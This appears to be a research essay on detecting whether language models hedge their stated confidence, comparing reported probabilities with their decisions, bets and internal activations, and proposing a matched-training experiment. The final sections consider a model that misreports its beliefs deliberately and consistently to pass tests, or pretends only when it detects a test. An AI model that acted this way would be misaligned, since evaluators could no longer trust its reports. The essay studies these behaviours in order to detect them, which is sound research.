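Raters who notice mistakes push the model back toward hedging. Suppose confident wording earns 0.4 points more, but a confident mistake loses 2 points if the rater notices it. Hedging then scores better when the chance of a noticed mistake is above 20%. If raters notice every mistake, the model should hedge whenever its chance of being right is below 80%. If they notice one in four, it should hedge only when that chance is below 20%. The pressure toward overconfidence should therefore be strongest on questions that raters can't easily check.

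Models are often very overconfident by the time researchers start calibrating them. Tan and colleagues cite earlier findings of overconfidence after reinforcement learning, including those in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. In their own tests, the standard instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 (3B) initially stated an average confidence of 95% on BigMath but got 25% of the answers right. Preference training, pretraining and earlier rewards for right answers may each have contributed, but we can't separate their effects using these figures.

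### Which pressures raise stated confidence and which lower it

| Pressure in training | Likely effect on stated confidence | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding right answers alone | Too high | Add a Brier penalty, as in RLCR |
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | Usually too extreme | Leave out the division |
| Raters who prefer confident wording | Too high | Have raters check the answers |
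| Higher cost for slight overconfidence than for slight underconfidence | Somewhat too low | Use RLCR's even penalty |
| Errors that count more when the answer is wrong | Too low | Weight both kinds of error equally |

The first two pressures have the best experimental support, and they mainly produce overconfidence. The fourth has little support so far, because the reward schemes with this asymmetry rarely made models underconfident.

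The fifth is the one-sided penalty from the first section. It gives a model the clearest reason to hedge, because even perfect training would teach it to shade its report. All the schemes that Tan and colleagues trained with satisfy the honesty condition, including those that reward deliberate failure. They therefore tested slight asymmetries around an honest optimum, but never a reward under which the highest-scoring report is dishonest.

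## Testing whether a model's stated probability is hedged

Suppose a developer trains a language model with a squared penalty that counts four times as much when the event doesn't happen. The evidence in a question supports a probability of 70%, but the trained model says 37%, which minimizes the expected penalty if the probability is 70%. The model may still hold a probability of 70% and state a lower one, which would be a hedged credence. Training may instead have lowered the probability it holds, so that it sincerely reports a mistaken belief. Or the model may have no stable belief about the event, and training may have changed only how it answers one kind of question.

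Here, a model counts as holding a probability if one number predicts both its answers to differently worded questions and its decisions when mistakes carry known penalties. If the model is hedging, it should say 37% but decide as if the chance were 70%, whereas if its belief has changed, its decisions should also fit 37%. If it has no stable belief, the probability implied by its decisions should change with the wording of the question.

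We can't predict from the reward alone which of these to expect, because the weighted penalty has the same effect as an ordinary Brier penalty for an event with a 37% chance. If a model learns about outcomes only through its rewards, it has no way to distinguish errors being penalized more when the event doesn't happen from the event being rarer than it estimated. Both push its report to 37%, so we have to look at answers and decisions that the reward didn't cover.

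### Changing the stakes and reversing the question

The easiest test is to change the stakes described in the prompt while keeping the evidence fixed. RiskEval did this and found that stated confidence barely changed, but that doesn't rule out hedging, because a habit learned in training could persist whatever penalty the prompt describes. A better test for such a habit is to tell the model that an honest report will score best and see whether its stated probability changes.

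In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) told models answering medical questions that a squared-error penalty would apply to their probabilities. The probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama 4 Scout's changed considerably more. The published measure doesn't show whether Llama's probabilities rose or fell, so the change could reflect instability rather than hedging.

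Another test is to ask the model separately for the probability of the event and of its negation. The hedging this test can detect depends on which errors the model has learned to avoid. The table assumes the model believes the event is 70% likely.

| What the model has learned | Report for the event | Report for its negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal penalties | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Errors count four times as much if the event doesn't happen | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
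| Errors count four times as much if the claim in the question is false | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

If the probabilities a model states for a claim and its negation add up to well below one, this suggests that the model tends to understate the probability of any claim it is given. A sum of one doesn't rule out hedging, because a model that shifts its reports toward one outcome raises one probability and lowers the other by the same amount.

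*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports probabilities that were too high, the opposite of what cautious hedging would produce. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. At most one of the distinct answers to a question can be right, so their probabilities should sum to no more than one. The sums differed from one by an average of 5.1. A sum can't be below zero, so most of that gap must come from sums far above one. The model was nearly certain of several incompatible answers to the same question.

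Matta and colleagues also compared two-step questions with their second steps. A question about where a film's director was born becomes easier if the prompt names the director, so confidence shouldn't fall. Confidence measured by how often sampled answers agreed was lower for the easier question 31% of the time. Stated confidence was lower only 4.9% of the time, but mainly because nearly all of it was close to 100%. They point out that a violation shows only that the model lacks coherent beliefs or that the measure doesn't reflect them. Hedging that varied from question to question could also produce violations.

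Small models may have no stable belief to hedge. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each model expressed its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and by choosing whether to answer when a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two. The highest correlation between any two of these measures was 0.25.

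The correlations were weak partly because 87% of the numerical answers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to compare. But the models also declined to answer in 27% of the cases where they had stated at least 90% confidence. Under that scoring rule, answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 67%, so a model that reported its actual confidence and maximized its expected score would have answered in all of those cases.

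### Comparing reports with bets and decisions

Bets can show differences in confidence that yes-or-no answers don't. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) asked three models to predict whether six others would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. The predicting models started with a million fictional coins and bet up to 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Predictions backed by at least 40,000 coins were right 99% of the time (168 of 170), while those backed by 1,000 or less were right 74% of the time.

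These stakes rank the predictions by confidence but don't give a probability for each. A model that spread a million coins evenly over the 150 predictions in a round could stake only about 6,700 on each, so a small stake could mean that the model was unsure or that it had better uses for the coins. The models also gave no probabilities to compare with their bets.

Yamin and colleagues developed a more formal comparison that doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. They asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another. If the stated probability is the model's belief, it should reflect all the information about the outcome that affects the model's decision. Among cases with the same stated probability, the decision should therefore not help predict the outcome.

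Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The model refers 40 of the patients to a specialist. Of those, 16 (40%) have the disease, compared with 14 (23%) of the other 60. The model's stated probability is perfectly calibrated, but it must have chosen the referrals using information that it left out of that probability.

The other condition is that decisions should shift consistently as the stated probability rises. Let *d*ₐ be how much more action *a* is worth if the patient has the disease than if not, and let *q*ₐ(*p*) be how often the model chooses that action when it states *p*. Then

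sum over actions of *q*ₐ(*p*) × *d*ₐ

must never fall as *p* rises, and must rise whenever the choices change. The researchers don't know the values of *d*ₐ, so they check whether any set of values makes this true.

Both conditions follow from a loose definition of rationality, in which the agent chooses its action frequencies to maximize expected utility minus a convex cost, and the evidence affects its choices only through its belief. The convex cost allows for some randomness or a pull toward default behaviour. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some near-rational agent could sincerely hold the stated probabilities and behave exactly as the model does.

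One study tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, in which the models could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision carried information about the outcome that the stated probability lacked. The models' choices clearly shifted in line with their stated probabilities in 9 combinations. The results were inconclusive in 6, and Llama's choices on the fever task were inconsistent with its stated probabilities.

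To measure how much information the stated probability left out, the researchers predicted the outcome from that probability alone, then added the decision as a second predictor. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama, but by only 5% to 6% for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 at either level of reasoning. Some reductions were larger. On heart disease, for example, the error fell by 22% for DeepSeek and 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

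Neither condition can detect a constant weight ratio. If a model always shades its belief by the same ratio, each report corresponds to exactly one belief, so the decision adds no information beyond the report. Choices also still shift in the same direction as reports. The failures that Yamin and colleagues found show that reports leave out some information, perhaps because of rounding, random variation between conversations or hedging that differs between cases. They don't show that the reports are too low or too high.

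### Inferring one belief from many answers

Combining many answers makes random variation less of a problem. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three questions asked for a probability in some form and 13 asked for a decision. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could explain all the answers.

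For the most capable models, one hidden number per case, treated as the model's belief, could largely explain both the stated probabilities and the decisions. A belief inferred from the probability questions predicted the decisions well, and one inferred from the decisions predicted the stated probabilities well. Given two cases with different answers, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the results. For the best models, the single numerical probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This is good evidence that capable models have something like a stable belief in these settings, though weaker models did much worse.

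Smolin and Wilder also inferred the belief at which each model switches from one decision to the other. For a decision with hidden belief *z*, they fitted

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*.

The model is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of *z* equal −α/β. This inferred threshold was compared with the one in the prompt, which was stated in three equivalent ways: as a minimum probability, as the costs of the two possible mistakes, or as the payoffs of a bet.

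The method sets the scale of *z* from the model's stated probabilities, so a hedge would shift these thresholds. With a weight ratio of one quarter, a model that believes an event has a 20% probability would state 5.9%, so when told to act at 20%, it would seem to act at 5.9%.

| Threshold in the prompt | Inferred threshold if reports have a weight ratio of 1/4 |
|---|---|
| 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 5.9% |
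| 10% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 1.3% |

Smolin and Wilder plotted the thresholds of three models, and the most capable, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds. This counts against strong hedging in its reports, unless its decisions share the same bias. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described a bet. Hedged reports can't explain that difference, because they would shift the thresholds equally in all three versions of the prompt, but Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion might explain it.

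A threshold that shifts in all three versions could also reflect the model's own preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates a model's utility from its stated beliefs and its choices. If the model has shaded those beliefs, the estimated utility will be wrong by a corresponding amount, as with the estimates of human forecasters' costs. A later paper, *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), summarizes its finding as a tendency for models to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the user's.

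Beliefs can also form while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had each of two models reason about the same case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. A report from one conversation and a decision from another can therefore disagree even if the model was sincere in both. Researchers should reuse the same reasoning or average over many runs.

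### Looking inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can also study its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates some quantity from the activations. In steering, researchers add a chosen pattern to the activations and check whether the output changes.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to trace where Gemma 3 27B gets its stated confidence. The model saw a trivia question with its own earlier answer and then rated its confidence. Steering at the line break after the answer raised or lowered the rating, but steering one position later had no effect. The researchers also replaced the activations at the line break with those from a question on which the model had been less confident. This lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the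 same.

The model therefore seems to assess its answer before it reaches the request for a rating, and to retrieve that assessment later. Hedging could occur at either stage. Kumaran and colleagues also found that several measures of the probabilities of the answer's words explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations after the answer explained 38%. Stated confidence draws on information beyond the word probabilities, so a gap between the two is weak evidence of hedging.

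A probe trained to predict which of a model's answers are right may not reveal the model's real belief. Because the researcher trains it on labels showing which answers were right, it can learn connections that the model never makes. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions about minor painters right, and a probe can identify the topic from the model's activations. The probe will learn to output 30% for these questions even if the model treats them like any others. Its output reflects how well the outcome can be predicted from the activations, and the model itself may predict it less well.

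Ghosh and colleagues found a related problem with probes that predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. They took each probe at the earliest layer where it worked and compared it with a classifier given only the words in the question. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, the probe did no better than the classifier. Kumaran and colleagues could also read correctness and confidence from activations at positions where steering had no effect.

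Training can even leave information in place after the model has mostly stopped using it. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict sequences from a known random process, then trained them to choose actions whose reward depended on only part of what they had learned. After supervised training on example actions, information that was irrelevant to the reward but still useful for predicting the next symbol was 98% as recoverable as before. But all the information irrelevant to the reward, taken together, had only 15% of its earlier effect on the models' choices.

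If a probe still recovers an estimate of 70% from a model whose stated probability is 37%, the model may be hedging, or it may still encode its old estimate without using it. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to change the activations that encode the estimate and see whether the model's decisions change.

### Confidence that follows commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested how well stated confidence predicts a model's later choices and its accuracy. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well confidence separated kept answers from withdrawn ones, and right answers from wrong ones. The measure was how often a randomly chosen answer from the first group had higher confidence than one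 from the second, where 0.5 is chance. Across 46 comparisons, it was on average 0.16 higher for kept versus withdrawn answers than for right versus wrong ones.

Even if stated confidence were an honest estimate of correctness, it would predict a model's later decision better than it predicts correctness, because a decision based on a confidence threshold follows confidence more closely than the truth does. To account for this, Kumaran took four models that answered without written reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that the answer's calibrated probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the later decision, with a median score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness.

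The reports and decisions changed together here, whereas a hedging model's decisions should follow its belief and diverge from its report. Something besides the evidence evidently affects these reports, but a mistaken belief would explain the pattern better than hedging. So would a general readiness to stand by an answer, if it affects both the report and the decision.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tried to separate confidence from the rule that turns it into a decision. Steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. The researchers attributed 67% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule. This split is less informative than it looks because their measure of confidence included the model's probability of abstaining, which is almost the same as the outcome.

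Training may mainly change the final number. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the same confidence reward as RLCR, and its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The model's predictions changed mainly where it wrote the confidence figure, and its internal representations kept much of their structure. Training can apparently change a report a lot without a comparable change in the representations behind it, so asymmetric training could plausibly produce a hedged report. But this experiment used a symmetric reward, and representations can look similar overall even if the part that encodes the belief has shifted slightly.

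### An experiment with matched models

The most direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same questions and vary only the reward. A useful template is the study by Sun and colleagues, who trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B to report accurate probabilities, to make good decisions, or to do both. In one of their tasks, each question included a table of past cases from which the model could work out the true probability.

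All copies in the new experiment would first learn to report honestly under the Brier penalty and to follow the costs given in a prompt. One copy would then continue with the Brier penalty, while another would get the penalty that counts four times as much if the event doesn't happen. Neither would receive further rewards for decisions. The prompts wouldn't mention the weights, and the trainer would omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation because that division can skew reports by itself.

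The researchers would then give both copies new questions, asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. By varying the costs, they could find the probability implied by each copy's decisions. They could also ask for decisions about a related event that happens 90% of the time if the original event does and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The table shows the results we would expect when the evidence supports a probability of 70% for the original event.

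| Measurement | Brier copy | Asymmetric copy, hedged report | Asymmetric copy, changed belief | Asymmetric copy, no stable belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 in the trained wording, but varies in others |
| Probability implied by decisions | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.37 | Varies with the wording |
| Probability of the related event implied by decisions | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.46 | Varies with the wording |

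Only decisions with a threshold between 37% and 70% can distinguish a hedge from a changed belief. A model that is hedging and a model whose belief has changed would both act if told to act above 20%, and neither would act if told to act above 90%. Of the nine thresholds that Sun and colleagues used, only 40%, 50% and 60% would help distinguish them.

Sun and colleagues divide losses in a way that gives hedging a distinctive pattern. Suppose either mistake loses 5 points, so the threshold for acting is 50%. The expected loss is 1.5 points from acting and 3.5 from not acting. Someone who relied on the stated 37% wouldn't act, which adds 2 points to the expected loss. They call this increase the belief loss. They add an "optimization residual", the expected loss from the model's actual decision minus the expected loss from the decision its report implies.

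A hedging model acts, so its residual is −2, which cancels the belief loss. If the model's belief has changed, it doesn't act, so its residual is zero and the full loss of 2 remains. A negative residual alone doesn't prove hedging, so the comparison with the Brier copy is essential. Sun and colleagues found a negative average residual even in the original Qwen3-8B, on the table-based task when it decided after stating its probability.

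In training experiments, rewarding accurate probabilities improved a model's reports much more than its decisions in separate conversations. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but barely changed the reports. These rewards favoured the truth and gave the models no reason to hedge. So if asymmetric training lowers a model's reports but not its decisions, it may simply have taught the model a habit specific to one kind of question.

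To check how general the hedge is, the researchers could ask for the probability in forms that the training never used, such as odds or the expected number of events in 1,000 similar cases. A general hedge should lower all of these. If only the trained wording produces the lowered figure of 37%, the training may have changed a narrow habit, or the model may hedge only when it expects the penalty. Adding a description of the penalty to a question in one of the new forms should bring back the equivalent of 37% in a model that hedges selectively, but not in one with a narrow habit.

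The experiment also needs cases where researchers already know whether the report is hedged. For a hedged case, they could train an extra copy with the asymmetric penalty on its reports and ordinary rewards for its decisions. If training succeeds, this copy will report 37% but decide as if the chance were 70%. For an unhedged case, they could show the Brier copy evidence that supports 37%, which should change both its report and its decisions. If the tests can't distinguish these two cases, researchers can't trust them on the original asymmetric copy.

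Because all the copies start from the same model, the researchers could also take activations from the Brier copy after it has processed the evidence and insert them into the asymmetric copy before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues did a similar swap between questions. If the asymmetric copy's output is still 37%, the shading probably happens later, when the copy turns its estimate into a report. If the output is 70%, training probably changed the estimate. The researchers should try the swap on the known hedger first, since activations from one copy may not work properly in another.

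Another useful test would be to repeat the experiment with and without a penalty for moving away from the original model. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this penalty determined whether models kept using information that the reward ignored. With the penalty, a model might hedge its reports but decide as before, while without it, the model's decisions might change too.

### What the tests cannot exclude

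If the asymmetric copy reports 37% and also decides as if the chance were 37%, its preferences may have changed rather than its belief. A copy that still believes the chance is 70%, but has learned to weigh false alarms four times as heavily as the prompt specifies, will make the same decisions as a model that believes it is 37%.

The researchers could sometimes distinguish a low probability from an aversion to false alarms by reversing the decision and asking the model whether to prepare for the event's absence. A model that believes the event has a 37% chance will act as if its absence is 63% likely, while one that gives extra weight to all false alarms will act as if the absence is only 10% likely. But a model that has learned to count every loss four times as much when the event doesn't happen will also act as if the absence is 63% likely. More choices of this kind won't solve this identification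 problem. Tsakas's proxy questions might, although they are sensitive to small errors.

Outsiders usually have only the finished model. Without a matched copy that didn't get asymmetric training, they can't tell whether that training lowered a belief or the belief is too low for some other reason. They can check whether the model's reported probabilities disagree with its decisions, but if the two agree, either explanation is still possible.

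The tests also can't rule out a model that misreports deliberately and consistently. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass theirs. Such a model would say 37%, make every test decision as if it believed 37%, and answer questions about related events to match. Activation swaps might expose it, but only if the researchers could find where the model represents its hidden estimate and show that this estimate still affects its behavior.

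Pretending to believe a hedged probability leads to worse results when decisions have real consequences. In the example with a 50% threshold, deciding as if the chance were 37% loses 2 points on average each time. A model that can detect tests could avoid most of this loss by pretending only during them. Researchers should therefore compare its decisions in tests with those in ordinary use, where keeping up the pretence would make its work measurably worse.
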